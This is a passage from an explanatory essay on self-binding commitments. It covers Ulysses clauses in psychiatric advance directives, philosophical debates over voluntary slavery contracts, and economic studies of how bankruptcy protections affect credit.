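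The clause is weaker than its name suggests, because it keeps the directive in force but a proxy can use the directive to overrule the patient only if she lacks capacity. The proxy can agree to admit her to a mental health facility only if the directive specifically allows it, and only for the number of days the directive gives or the state's maximum, whichever is shorter. With such a clause, Jessica's remark to the nurse would have had no effect. But a professional would still have had to find that she lacked capacity, and if she objected, a second professional would normally have had to agree.

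Washington State makes self-binding the default. According to a summary by the Washington State Legislature, people cannot revoke a mental health directive while they are incapacitated unless the directive says they can. They must sign the directive before a notary or two witnesses. Providers must follow it as far as possible, unless the treatment is unavailable or falls outside accepted standards of care. Someone in the early stages of mania who still has capacity can revoke a Washington directive, but a Ulysses clause would already stop her from revoking if she had described those early signs as the event that triggers it.

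At least three states have enacted the 2023 act. Delaware was the first; its governor signed the bill on 30 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware Senate Bill 309* (2024), and the law took effect a year later. Delaware kept the Ulysses clause, which appears almost word for word in the Delaware Code's *Advance mental health-care directive* (2025). Utah followed in early 2025, according to the Medical Futility Blog's *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025). The corresponding section of its law, the Utah Code's *Advance mental health care directive* (2025), has been in force since January 2026 and omits the clause. Patients in Utah can still write a directive that covers only mental health care, but this section does not let them give up the power to revoke it.

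Oklahoma's version became law in May 2026 and takes effect in July 2027. The Oklahoma House of Representatives announced in *Ceremonial Signing Recognizes New Protections for Healthcare Decision-Making* (2026) that the law permits mental health directives and presumes that people have the capacity to revoke their decisions. The announcement does not mention a Ulysses clause.

The Hawaii State Legislature considered one bill in 2025 and another in 2026. The second, *A Bill for an Act Relating to Health Care* (2026), included a Ulysses clause and barred relatives and heirs from acting as witnesses. Under the bill, an instruction could revoke a directive only if the patient expressly said so and someone had determined that she had capacity. The bill reached a second Senate draft, but it is unclear whether it became law.

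The Netherlands has allowed self-binding directives since 2008 and revised the rules in 2020. van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, explain that a directive can authorize compulsory care before a patient becomes dangerous enough for the ordinary law to permit it. One patient told them that she never reached that point, so without a directive nobody could have admitted her. But professionals still need legal authorization to act on a directive, and the procedure is long and complicated.

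Few other countries have anything similar. The study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* notes that ordinary directives are binding in German psychiatry but that German law has no explicit provision for self-binding ones. In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 2025 provides for "advance choice documents", in which patients can record the treatment they want. These should inform doctors' decisions, but a patient cannot use one to order her own detention.

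### What patients think, and how often directives are used

Some patients write self-binding agreements even where no law supports them. *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions* (Gergel, 2022) gives the example of the American psychologist Kay Redfield Jamison, who survived a suicide attempt during a severe bipolar episode. She has since asked in writing for hospital care and electroconvulsive therapy if it happens again, even if she is unwilling at the time.

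To find out how many patients might want this, researchers at King's College London worked with the charity Bipolar UK, which emailed a survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in October 2017. One question was whether it was a good idea for people to state that their advance plan should be respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) report in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* that 719 of the 932 participants with bipolar disorder, or 77 per cent, answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes".

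The better-known figure of 82 per cent comes from a smaller group, the 565 people who explained their answers clearly enough for the researchers to analyse. Of these, 463 endorsed the idea, 37 were ambivalent and 65 rejected it. Nearly nine in ten supporters said that illness distorted their thinking. About half of those who rejected the idea had practical worries, and two-fifths thought their judgement could still be valid when they were ill.

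Neither figure can be generalised to all bipolar patients. Only 5.6 per cent of the people on the mailing list, including carers, completed a questionnaire. Most of the 565 were white British, and about two-thirds had a degree or similar qualification. The question also began with the statement that some people thought self-binding was a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. Fewer may want it for themselves. Van Melle and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 69 per cent favoured having such a clause in their own directive. Among supporters, 36 per cent had been compulsorily detained, compared with 25 per cent of those who rejected the idea, so detention does not seem to have turned most of those who experienced it against self-binding.

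Actual use is much lower than these numbers suggest. Van Melle and colleagues report that very few people in the Netherlands have completed a directive and that professionals rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. They interviewed seven patients who had directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals saw greater control over care as the main benefit. The policy expert said that having a directive could reassure people enough for them to continue treatment voluntarily. But the researchers found their interviewees through psychiatrists with experience of directives, so people who had tried one and given it up may be missing from the sample.

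Jessica's case suggests that a directive may do little if staff don't refer to it. Her electronic records carried an alert that staff must read her plan in a crisis. At least 13 professionals dealt with her in the lead-up to her detention, but only two referred to the plan when deciding on treatment, and both had worked in a team with doctors from the research project. Writing a plan also takes time, which in the pilot study averaged 38 minutes with a facilitator and another 78 in a meeting with a clinician. Changing the law on revocation would not solve either problem.

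### The ethical literature

*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 academic articles on the ethics of these directives. The most common argument in favour, found in 38 articles, was that they increase patients' autonomy, while the most common objection, found in 26, was that they reduce it. Some authors worried that doctors or relatives might pressure patients into signing, or that staff might act too early. Other concerns were the difficulty of assessing capacity (18 articles) and the assumption that past wishes should take priority over present ones (15 articles).

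The reviewers counted every reason an article mentioned, whether or not its author accepted it, so these numbers show what scholars discuss more than what they believe. Only seven of the articles offered empirical evidence.

One objection in this literature is based on John Stuart Mill's argument that a contract to become a slave should be void because the person uses their freedom to give it up. But a slave gives up freedom permanently, while Jessica wanted to lose some for a few weeks to recover the ability to run her life. The comparison would fit better if staff could keep applying a directive after she regained capacity.

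The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has called for the abolition of all compulsory treatment. On that view, a patient's earlier request cannot justify overriding her later refusal. Gergel and colleagues reply that some people with severe mental illness want to be able to ask for such treatment, and that human rights advocates should take their views into account.

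### Dworkin and Dresser on earlier and later wishes

The best-known dispute over whether an earlier or a later wish should govern concerns dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student had described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She painted the same picture every day and enjoyed reading mysteries, though she seemed to jump around in them at random. Dworkin imagined that years earlier, while competent, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. In this hypothetical, she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

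Dworkin thought that respecting Margo's autonomy meant following the directive. People have what he called experiential interests, in enjoying what they do, and critical interests, in living the kind of life they think is good. Someone might want to be close to her children because she thinks her life would be worse without it, and not just because their company is pleasant. Dworkin thought the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives by such convictions. Margo can still enjoy a sandwich, but she can no longer judge how her life as a whole should go, so her earlier judgement is the one that counts. He called this "precedent autonomy". He accepted that a community might find it unforgivable to let such a happy woman die, but he insisted that treating her would violate her autonomy.

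Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people plan their lives around convictions as coherent as Dworkin assumed, since many take life as it comes. A healthy person also knows little about what dementia will be like for her, and may not foresee that she will be content. Patients normally get to reconsider a decision as they learn more, but a directive stops Margo's earlier self from reconsidering. Dresser thought the state should protect the patient who now exists, and that doctors should not withhold simple treatment from someone who is enjoying her life.

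Patients disagree about how far a directive should bind. In 1992, Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how much freedom they would give their doctor and proxy to override their directive if they developed advanced Alzheimer's. Thirty-nine per cent would allow none, while 31 per cent would give them complete freedom. A law that always favoured the earlier wish, or always the later one, would therefore disappoint many people.

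Dresser's objections are weaker against Jessica's plan than against Margo's directive. Jessica had been manic several times, so she knew what she was planning for far better than a healthy person imagining dementia does. She could also recover and say whether staff had done the right thing, which Margo never could. Psychiatrists sometimes defend compulsory treatment by arguing that patients are grateful afterwards, which is known as the "thank you" theory. Stephenson and colleagues point out that Jessica's case is stronger because she also asked beforehand. Many patients do approve later, but far from all, and some people with bipolar disorder value mania as part of who they are.

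Dworkin's argument also fits Jessica less well than Margo. Margo had lost the ability to form convictions about her life, while someone in a manic state may have many and defend them energetically. The case for holding Jessica to her plan depends more on the facts that illness had impaired her judgement and that she wanted the same thing before and after it. If either were untrue, putting her earlier wish first would be hard to justify.

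### Why a directive is not an offer

These laws show that a legal system can let people give up a later choice, and even let them authorize others to enforce that decision by force. But Jessica's plan was for her own benefit. Unlike the shopkeeper who paid the cabinetmaker in advance, Jessica's psychiatrist had paid nothing and would have had no claim for damages if she had revoked the plan.

A lender or employer could not easily use a Ulysses clause to secure a promise. If a bank made the clause a condition of a loan, the witnesses might struggle to attest that the borrower had signed without undue influence. More importantly, the clause protects a patient's considered wishes from the effects of illness, whereas a creditor also wants protection against a borrower who is well and has changed her mind. Neither the Ulysses clause nor Washington's rule offers that protection, since a patient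 with capacity can revoke her directive unless the event she described is occurring.

Jessica's new employer might have felt safer hiring her if it had known about her plan. But the employer would have had no right to make her keep the plan, and she could have withdrawn it on any day she was well.

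## Three views on whether people should be free to bind themselves completely

Some laws let a patient like Jessica authorize others to override her for a few weeks, but hardly any country today would enforce a promise to obey another person for life. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether this refusal protects freedom or restricts it. Some think people may sell whatever they own, including themselves. Others think certain rights cannot pass from one person to another, whatever the parties sign. A third, more practical view is that people could bind themselves completely, and a few would gain by it, but the law should not help them.

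The test case is voluntary slavery. Vandenberg and Block, in *The Case in Favor of the Voluntary Slave Contract*, use the philosopher Danny Frederick's definition, under which the slave must obey all the buyer's commands from an agreed date. The buyer may use force to make her obey, and she cannot leave unless he releases her. Frederick notes in *The Possibility of Contractual Slavery* (2016) that almost all contemporary philosophers reject slavery. Their reasons differ, and some of those reasons also count against milder commitments, such as a few years' indenture or a waiver of bankruptcy.

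### What people own, they may sell

Libertarians think the state should do little more than protect people, their property and their contracts. Robert Nozick, who gave this position its best-known academic defence, asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery. He answered, "I believe that it would." He thought it would also let people commit themselves permanently never to make such a sale. The economist Walter Block has defended voluntary slavery since 1969, and his case comes down to four steps:

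1. People own their bodies and their labour.
2. Owners may sell what they own on any terms a buyer accepts, as long as they violate nobody else's rights.
3. Someone who sells all her future labour, along with the right to compel it, violates nobody else's rights.
4. The law should therefore allow the sale and enforce it.

People already sell their labour by the hour, the month or the year. Philmore (1982), in *The Libertarian Case for Slavery*, argued that a lifetime contract differs mainly in its length. On this view, a worker who dreads unemployment gets little security from an ordinary job, but could get food, clothing and shelter for life by selling all her labour at once. Philmore also appealed to a theorem by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu. They proved that competitive markets are efficient, in the sense that nobody can gain unless someone else loses, but their model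 assumes that people can trade every future good and service, including their own labour. The theorem adds little to the case, because real economies lack markets for most future goods, so it would not apply to them even if lifetime labour contracts were legal.

"J. Philmore" was a pseudonym of David Ellerman, who opposed slavery contracts and was writing ironically. The article ends by praising libertarianism for laying the "true moral foundation for economic and political slavery". Ellerman (2010), in *Inalienable Rights*, calls the article a spoof of Nozick. He wanted to show how weak the usual liberal objections were, so that philosophers would return to an older and better one. Even the contract in the spoof was less binding than the one Block defends, because the worker could leave at any time by paying damages and nobody could force her to return.

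Serious defenders of voluntary slavery rely heavily on desperate cases. Frederick (2014) notes that Block and the philosopher Stephen Kershnar both think it is sometimes the lesser evil, for example when a parent sells himself to pay for his family's food or medical treatment. In Vandenberg and Block's version, a woman's child will die without treatment that costs 10 million dollars. A rich man pays for it, and in return she becomes a slave on his plantation. Each values what they get more than what they give up. But if no court will enforce the deal, he has no reason to pay, because she could leave as soon as the child recovered.

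The eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau objected that a slave gets nothing from such a contract, since she loses the right to claim what her master owes her. Vandenberg and Block answer that the master can pay before the slavery begins. This seems right, and in the mother's case the doctors would already have spent the money.

The example gives a strong reason to let the mother promise something, though not as strong a reason to let her promise everything. Suppose her work is worth $50,000 a year to the rich man beyond the cost of keeping her. Over forty years, that comes to $2 million, ignoring interest, so he would never pay $10 million just for the work. If he paid out of kindness, he would not need a slave. He must want power over her for some other reason, and opponents of slavery have good grounds for denying him that. If the treatment instead cost $200,000, her work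 would repay him in four years, so a fixed term of service would be enough.

The most direct objection to Block is that people do not own themselves in the way they own a car. Kinsella (1998), himself a libertarian, rejects the second step for a person's body in *Inalienability and Punishment*. He argues that people can give up outside objects because they acquired them by deciding to take and keep them, but nobody acquires their own body this way. He concludes that a promise can transfer a car for good, but that someone who agrees to let another person use force on her may still change her mind.

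Vandenberg and Block reply that if people could withdraw from a deal whenever they changed their minds, no contract would be safe. A man who had sold his car could demand it back. They add that a slave who runs away is stealing herself from her master, so he may use force to get her back. That assumes the sale was valid, which is the point in dispute. The comparison with the car also fails, because the seller has nothing left to do once the buyer drives away, while the mother would still have decades of work ahead of her. A court could make her pay damages for breaking her promise without making her do the work.

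### Mill on the freedom to give up freedom

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others, but he approved of laws that void slavery contracts. His reason for leaving people alone was that a voluntary choice is evidence that what they choose is good for them, or at least bearable. A worker who can quit provides new evidence every day she stays, while someone who sells herself into slavery provides it only when she signs. She also uses her liberty to give up all future use of it. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom could not require that anyone be "free not to be free".

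Mill's passage on slavery fits so poorly with the rest of the book that Archard (1990) devoted a whole article to it, *Freedom Not to be Free*. One reading is that Mill lapsed into the paternalism he usually opposed. The evidence for this is that he introduces slavery as an example of a promise that the law sets aside because it injures the person who made it. Another reading is that he was describing a limit built into his principle. If we leave people alone so that they can go on choosing, that reason doesn't support a choice that ends all later ones. The second reading seems better, because Mill never claims that a person who sells herself into slavery has misjudged her interests.

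The mother's case is a problem for part of Mill's argument. She did not sell herself for her own good, so her signature was not evidence that slavery would be good for her. Mill's only remaining objection is that she would be using her liberty to destroy it. Block could answer that giving up her liberty was a better use of it than keeping it.

Mill saw that his reasoning applied well beyond slavery, but he thought the necessities of life limited it, since people constantly have to accept some restrictions on their freedom. He reported the Prussian philosopher Wilhelm von Humboldt's opinion that promises of personal service should never be legally binding beyond a limited time. That rule would allow Johanna Wagner's three-month engagement, but probably not Mary Clark's twenty years of service.

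### Can anyone hand over their will?

The economist Murray Rothbard was as committed a libertarian as Nozick, but he thought voluntary slavery was a contradiction. He argued that a labourer who obeys willingly is not a slave, and that once he changes his mind and the master uses force, the arrangement is no longer voluntary. Judge Holman reasoned in much the same way when he freed Mary Clark.

Vandenberg and Block object that a slave may be content. They cite Stephen, the head slave in the film *Django Unchained*, who takes pride in serving his master but would be punished if he refused. They have a point, because Stephen is a slave because his master may use force against him, even if the master never needs to. Rothbard's argument still holds if it is read as a claim about enforcement, namely that the master's right to use force cannot rest on consent that the slave has withdrawn.

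Rothbard and the legal theorist Randy Barnett hold that people cannot give up control of their own will by contract. As Kinsella explains their reasoning, such a contract is like a promise to sell the sun: it is void from the start because the seller cannot deliver.

Kinsella agrees that the contract is void, but not on the grounds that people cannot transfer their will. The state may imprison a convicted robber even though he still has a will of his own. Guards can overcome his will without acquiring it, and a slave owner could do the same to a slave. Kinsella thinks the contract is void because the owner would not be justified in using force. In his view, people lose their protection against force only by attacking others, and a promise is not an attack. The slave may therefore withdraw her consent, and her latest decision overrides her earlier promise.

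This is clearer than the argument about the will, but the rule about the most recent decision needs an exception. When Jessica was manic, her most recent decision was that staff should ignore her plan. Few people would say that staff had to follow that decision if she had lost the capacity to decide. Block could also ask why a later decision should override an earlier one that someone else has already paid for.

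Barnett answers the question about payment, and *Slavery Contracts and Inalienable Rights* (Long, 1994) illustrates his answer with a man who takes 200 drakhmas to paint a customer's dog and then leaves town. The customer may not force him to paint the dog, but she gave him the money only on condition that he did the work, so she can reclaim it, with damages for the time she was without it. Long would treat a slavery contract the same way. Someone who accepted 2,000 drakhmas for a lifetime of obedience could leave at any time, but he would owe the 2,000 drakhmas plus damages. Rothbard's version was slightly more lenient, because a worker who left would return only a proportionate share of the price.

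If the painter has spent the 200 drakhmas, then on this theory he is keeping someone else's property without her consent, which sounds like theft. Kinsella notes that Barnett would allow the authorities to make a criminal work to compensate his victim. If leaving a job without repaying an advance counted as that kind of wrong, Alonzo Bailey could have been made to work off his 15 dollars under guard, and a theory that rules out slavery would have allowed peonage. Long avoids this by saying that a worker who cannot repay has an ordinary debt.

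### Ellerman on responsibility

Ellerman thinks that most liberal critics of slavery objected only to its harshest forms. John Locke, for example, said that nobody could give another person the power to kill him, but he accepted that people might sell themselves into what he called "drudgery". Ellerman prefers an idea he finds in Francis Hutcheson, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Hutcheson pointed out that people can really hand over their goods, but no one can change a sincere judgement because somebody else orders it. Ellerman's own argument runs as follows:

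1. A contract to transfer something is valid only if the owner can actually transfer it.
2. The owner of a tool can transfer it, because a borrower can take over the decisions about its use and the responsibility for the results.
3. People cannot transfer their own actions in this way. Someone who obeys an order has still decided to obey it and shares responsibility for what follows.
4. A slavery contract gives a person the legal position of a tool, as though she had made the transfer.
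5. No one can carry out such a contract, so it is invalid even if everyone consented to it.

Crime illustrates this best. If a man lends his shovel to a burglar without knowing what it is for, the burglar alone is responsible for the break-in. If he hires himself out to the burglar and digs the tunnel, he is guilty too, and no court would accept that he was only a tool. Slave-owning societies recognized this when it suited them. *Inalienable Rights: Part I*, a shorter essay by Ellerman, quotes a pre-Civil War Alabama court that held that slaves were persons when they committed crimes but things under civil law.

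Unlike Rothbard's contradiction, this argument applies even if the slave never changes their mind, because a contented slave like Stephen still makes decisions and is still responsible for them.

### Does the argument condemn ordinary jobs?

Ellerman accepts that his objection to voluntary slavery also condemns employment. In an ordinary firm, the employer owns what the workers produce and pays the costs, and the workers are treated as having only supplied a service, much as someone might supply a machine. But he argues that workers also make decisions and share responsibility for the results, whether they work for a day or a lifetime and however well they are paid. He would replace employment with firms whose workers are legal members, so that they jointly own the product and owe the costs. The Philmore article had argued that any decisive objection to voluntary slavery would also condemn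 employment, and treated that as a reason to reject the objection. Writing under his own name, Ellerman keeps the objection and rejects employment.

A simple example suggests that he is wrong about employment. A baker hires an assistant for a day, and she bakes forty loaves. She has promised to follow reasonable instructions and agreed that the baker will own the loaves and pay for the flour. She can do all of this and still be responsible for her actions. The law doesn't treat her as a tool either, since a customer she carelessly scalds can usually sue her as well as the baker.

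Ellerman would reply that the agreement about the loaves is itself the fiction. Two people made the loaves, so both should own them and owe for the flour. But people often agree to shift the costs and benefits of what they do without denying that they did it. A driver who causes a crash is responsible for it even though her insurer pays. Workers may well deserve a larger share of what they produce, or a vote in how the firm is run, but the argument for that has to be about fairness or power.

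However, a slavery contract can survive Ellerman's argument for the same reason. A careful lawyer could draft one in which the mother promises to obey for life and accepts that her master may use force, but remains legally responsible for everything she does. It would meet Frederick's definition without requiring anyone to pretend that she was a thing. Ellerman's argument is strong against legal systems that denied slaves any standing in civil law, and against the old law of coverture, which merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's. But it does not rule out a bare promise of lifelong obedience enforced by violence. The most obvious difference between the mother and the baker's assistant is that the assistant can leave, and Ellerman's argument does not take that into account.

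### Why the law might withhold the power

The right to leave is central for those who think the law should refuse complete commitments even though people are capable of making them. Their case is a combination of several arguments:

1. When someone signs, a court cannot reliably tell a considered bargain from one made out of fear, need or poor judgement.
2. If she has bound herself completely, she cannot correct a mistake or escape bad treatment.
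3. Part of the cost falls on people who never agreed to the contract.
4. Promises backed by money, property or a short term of service provide much of the benefit at a lower risk.
5. The law should therefore enforce limited commitments and refuse complete ones.

There is good historical reason to accept the first step. Defenders of slavery have claimed that people consented to it in very unlikely circumstances. Ellerman quotes Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century jurist, who thought a child born to a slave owed the master a lifetime of work in return for food and care. In 1861 Samuel Seabury, an American clergyman, defended slavery in the South as an implied contract. There were also explicit requests. According to Philmore, North Carolina's legislature considered a bill in 1858 to let Emily Hooper, a Black citizen of Liberia, return to slavery under her former owner. The bill described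 this as voluntary, as Lucy's forty-year indenture had. A court that enforced genuine slavery contracts would have to distinguish them from many claims of this kind.

Anthony Kronman, in *Paternalism and the Law of Contracts* (1983), gave a reason for the second step that applies even to people who choose carefully. He distinguished disappointment from regret. A woman who signs up for twenty years' work in a religious community will be disappointed if the food is bad. If she loses her faith in the third year, she may regret having joined, because she no longer shares the aims that led her to sign. Kronman thought that forcing people to keep serving aims they had abandoned would damage their self-respect. If she only owes damages, she has to pay for leaving but can start again.

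Someone might object that she knew she could lose her faith and wanted to stop herself from leaving if she did. This is a real drawback of Kronman's position, which keeps people from committing themselves to a cause as firmly as they might like. But she can still make leaving expensive, for example by giving the community her savings when she joins.

Margaret Jane Radin was more concerned with how sales affect people's understanding of themselves. In *Market-Inalienability* (1987), she argued that some things people may give away should not be for sale, because they are too closely tied to who a person is. Work and sex, for example, can be part of someone's identity. If everyone came to think of them as goods with a price, people might find it harder to value themselves and each other in any other way. She favoured partial limits on the market, such as minimum wages and safety rules, rather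 than a ban on paid work. These limits treat workers as more than a commodity.

Radin's argument supports restrictions on how people sell their labour, but it does not fully explain the ban on slavery, since the law also forbids people to give themselves away. She also recognized that banning a sale can hurt the people the ban is supposed to help, because it may take away a desperate person's best option. But allowing the sale may degrade her. Radin called this a double bind. The way out is to make people less desperate, but that may come too late to save the mother's child.

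### Costs to other people

A contract to bind oneself completely can harm people who did not sign it, most obviously children. If the mother saves her son by going to live on a plantation, someone else may have to bring him up. Mill took duties to children so seriously that in *On Liberty* he saw no tyranny in making a father work to support them if there was no other way. Taxpayers would also have to pay for the courts and police that returned runaways. Living among slaves may distress other people, as Calabresi and Melamed point out, though this harm is harder to measure.

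Other workers may suffer as well. Suppose that ten people apply for eight identical jobs. A job is worth 3,000 dollars to each of them, including 500 dollars for the right to leave it. If the law forbids them to give up this right, the employer picks at random, so each applicant has an eight-in-ten chance of a job and gains 2,400 dollars on average.

Now suppose that applicants may bind themselves to stay, and that the employer prefers those who do. The first to offer is sure of a job worth 2,500 dollars, which beats the 2,400 she could expect before. The others must match her offer, or the employer will choose her over them. Once all ten have bound themselves, their chances are back to eight in ten, and each can expect only 2,000 dollars, 400 less than before. Anyone who keeps the right to leave while the other nine give it up gets no job. All ten applicants would therefore vote for a law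 that removed the option to bind themselves.

Debra Satz makes a similar point about kidneys in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010). If moneylenders start to accept kidneys as security, poor people who will not pledge one may find it harder to borrow.

Opponents of a ban can find a good reply in Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill observes that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment. He argues that society does not protect the losers unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery, because competition is better for everyone in the long run. By the same reasoning, an applicant who offers to stay is arguably no different from one who offers to work harder.

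But in the example, even the applicants who get jobs are worse off than they would be in the same jobs under a ban. They have also given up the right that makes employers compete for workers, which was Justice Jackson's concern in *Pollock*. Mill defends free trade on the assumption that buyers can go elsewhere, which workers who have bound themselves cannot do.

The outcome depends on what the employer does with the gain. If reliable workers were so valuable that he hired all ten, each would get a job worth 2,500 dollars, more than the 2,400 they could expect under a ban. They would also be better off if he still hired eight but paid each of them more than 500 dollars extra for staying. The argument for a ban is therefore strongest where jobs are scarce and workers have little bargaining power, as in Alabama in 1907, and much weaker for a film star whom several studios want to hire.

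The Philmore article asked why the law should let people risk their security but not trade their freedom for security. Supporters of the ban should admit that it denies some people a contract they want, even when they have chosen carefully and the contract would harm nobody else. They have to say that this loss is worth accepting because a general rule protects many more people.

### The limits each view supports

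None of these writers worked through all four legal limits, so some of the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Legal limit | People may sell what they own | Some rights cannot be transferred | The law should withhold the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on slavery and peonage | Opposes it for people who truly consent | Supports it | Supports it |
| No court orders to perform personal services | Would let the parties agree to such orders | Supports it, with money as the remedy | Supports it, with possible exceptions for short contracts |
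| No advance waiver of the bankruptcy discharge | Would enforce the waiver | Gives it little support | Supports it |
| Power to revoke an advance directive | Would let patients give it up | Supports it while the patient has capacity | Supports it, but may allow self-binding with safeguards |

The bankruptcy limit divides the two groups that oppose slavery. Rothbard, Barnett and Long object to forced work, not to debt. A borrower who waives her discharge has not handed over her will, so their argument does not require a court to cancel her debt. Justice Sutherland went further and treated a person's power to earn a living as a personal liberty. Kronman's reasoning also supports the limit, because someone who must give up most of her wages for decades cannot easily start again. Jackson's arguments about impulse and harm to families support it too.

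The three views disagree less about self-binding directives. Nozick and Block would have little reason to stop Jessica from giving up her power to revoke her directive. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that people should normally only warn someone about a danger to himself, such as an unsafe bridge. But he made an exception for anyone who was delirious or too excited to reflect, which would cover severe mania. Those who worry about exploitation can accept a directive that needs witnesses, lasts a few weeks and gives no creditor power over the patient.

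All three views allow partial self-binding. Block would let people sell any share of their future labour, from a month to a lifetime. Long and Barnett would let them back a promise with as much money or property as they liked, as long as nobody could make them work. Those who would deny people the power to bind themselves completely can still allow short terms of service between well-advised people, as Krawiec and Oman propose. None of this would help the mother much if she had no property and no court could make her work. She could offer to repay the rich man out of her wages, but under current American law she could not make a binding promise never to seek a bankruptcy discharge.

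## What borrowers and workers gain and lose when they cannot bind themselves

The mother with a sick child is an extreme case. Far more people want an ordinary loan or job, and the limits on self-binding may leave them worse off too. Economists have tried to measure this effect by comparing places with different laws and by following what lenders and employers did after a law changed. They have learned much more about loans than about jobs.

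### A profitable machine that nobody will finance

In *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, Hart and Moore (1991) worked out how much people can borrow for a project if they can always walk away from it. If the borrower leaves in their model, the lender can take the project's equipment but not her savings, and nobody may jail her. The model leaves out interest, and both sides know in advance what the project will earn.

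Suppose the cabinetmaker wants a machine that costs 30,000 dollars and lasts two years. With her skill, it would earn 20,000 a year, for a total profit of 10,000. Without her skill, a lender who took the machine could rent it out for only 6,000 a year. If she has no savings, she might ask to borrow the 30,000 and offer to repay 15,000 at the end of each year.

Once she has the machine, she can threaten to quit unless the lender reduces the debt. If he refuses and takes the machine, he will collect 12,000 in rent over the two years. If he agrees, the project will earn 40,000 for them to divide. Hart and Moore assume that the two sides bargain on equal terms, so the lender gets either half of the project's remaining earnings or what the equipment would earn without the borrower, whichever is more. Here he would settle for 20,000 and lose 10,000 on the loan. Because he expects this, he will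 not lend her 30,000.

The lender will lend 20,000, which the borrower can repay at 10,000 a year. She cannot leave more than 10,000 for the second year, because by then the machine has only 20,000 left to earn and she could bargain the debt down to half of that. If she has 10,000 in savings, she can add it to the loan, buy the machine and finish with 20,000. If she has no savings, nobody buys the machine and the profit is lost.

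At the start of any year, then, she can credibly owe at most

max(L, R/2),

where R is what the project will still earn with her and L is what the equipment would still earn without her. Projects that pay off late face a tighter limit. In one of Hart and Moore's examples, a project earns 0, 1, 10 and 26 over four periods, or 37 in all, but the borrower can raise only 19 towards its cost. By the start of the third period it has earned only 1 to repay the lender with, and he can count on no more than 18 of the 36 still to come.

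Better collateral would solve the cabinetmaker's problem. If the machine could earn 15,000 a year without her, the lender could recover the full 30,000 by taking it, so he would lend her the whole price. A court order to keep working on the agreed terms would also solve it, because she could no longer credibly threaten to quit. In this example, the legal limits therefore cost her 10,000 dollars in profit.

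Real borrowers are usually less constrained than the borrower in the model. She loses no reputation if she defaults and would earn nothing without the equipment, so the equipment is all she has to lose. Hart and Moore also concede that their bargaining procedure may seem ad hoc, although they suspect that other procedures would give broadly similar results. In the model, lenders foresee the threat to quit and avoid the loans that would go wrong, so the cost is the loans they don't make. Default statistics cannot include these loans, so researchers have to compare borrowers under different laws.

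### Borrowing in states that protect debtors

American states differ in how much property a bankrupt person may keep. These exemptions are separate from the rule against waiving the discharge, but they affect lenders similarly because they reduce what a creditor can collect after a default.

*Personal Bankruptcy and Credit Supply and Demand* (Gropp, Scholz and White, 1997) uses a 1983 national survey of household finances to compare similar households in states with high and low bankruptcy exemptions. In the high-exemption states, households with many assets had more debt, while those with few assets had less and found credit harder to get. Low-asset households in those states also seemed to pay higher interest on car loans. High exemptions, which many people regard as help for poorer borrowers, had apparently shifted credit towards richer ones.

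This makes some sense for the richer households. They have property to protect, so a generous exemption makes borrowing safer for them, and they can still offer collateral. The result for poorer households is harder to explain. Many owned so little that they could have kept all of it in nearly every state, so a higher exemption should not have changed what a lender could take from them. Lenders may have tightened their standards for everyone without obvious wealth because they could not tell who owned what. Or the states may have differed in some way the survey did not record, in which case bankruptcy law was not the cause.

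The data are also old. Gropp and colleagues report 313,000 personal bankruptcies in 1983, and by 2010 there were about 1.5 million a year.

In a more recent study, *It's not (only) personal, it's business*, Cole, Damm and colleagues (2025) similarly found that stronger protection for individuals reduced the credit available to small businesses. They compared lending across state borders, where exemptions change abruptly but local economic conditions are often similar. Exemptions protect people, not companies, but they affect business loans because owners of small firms often have to guarantee those loans personally or pledge their own property. A cabinetmaker in a state with generous exemptions can keep more of her tools if her business fails, but she may have more trouble getting a loan.

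### What lenders did after the 2005 bankruptcy reform

The reform that introduced the means test also made bankruptcy slower and more expensive. Debtors had to take two courses, and the average cost of a Chapter 7 case rose from 868 to 1,309 dollars. According to *The Economic Consequences of Bankruptcy Reform* (Gross, Kluender and colleagues, 2021), a rush to file before the new rules took effect in October 2005 added more than 750,000 cases, and the filing rate then fell by about half. Even after allowing for the rush, there were roughly a million fewer bankruptcies over the next two years than there would have been without the reform.

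Supporters of the reform had predicted that lenders would pass on their savings as lower interest rates, while critics expected lenders to keep the money. Because the law applied to the whole country, Gross and colleagues compared people with different credit scores rather than people in different states. Those with scores above the median had less than a 0.3 per cent chance of filing in any year, so the reform could hardly reduce it. Among subprime borrowers, who have low scores, the yearly chance fell by an average of 1.75 percentage points. If lenders were passing on their savings, interest rates should have fallen most for this group.

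In about 380,000 credit-card offers mailed to American households between 2004 and 2007, each one-percentage-point fall in the yearly risk of bankruptcy was associated with an interest rate 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points lower. For subprime borrowers as a whole, rates fell by 1.26 to 1.58 points. Someone who owed 5,000 dollars on a card at the new rate would have saved 63 to 79 dollars a year.

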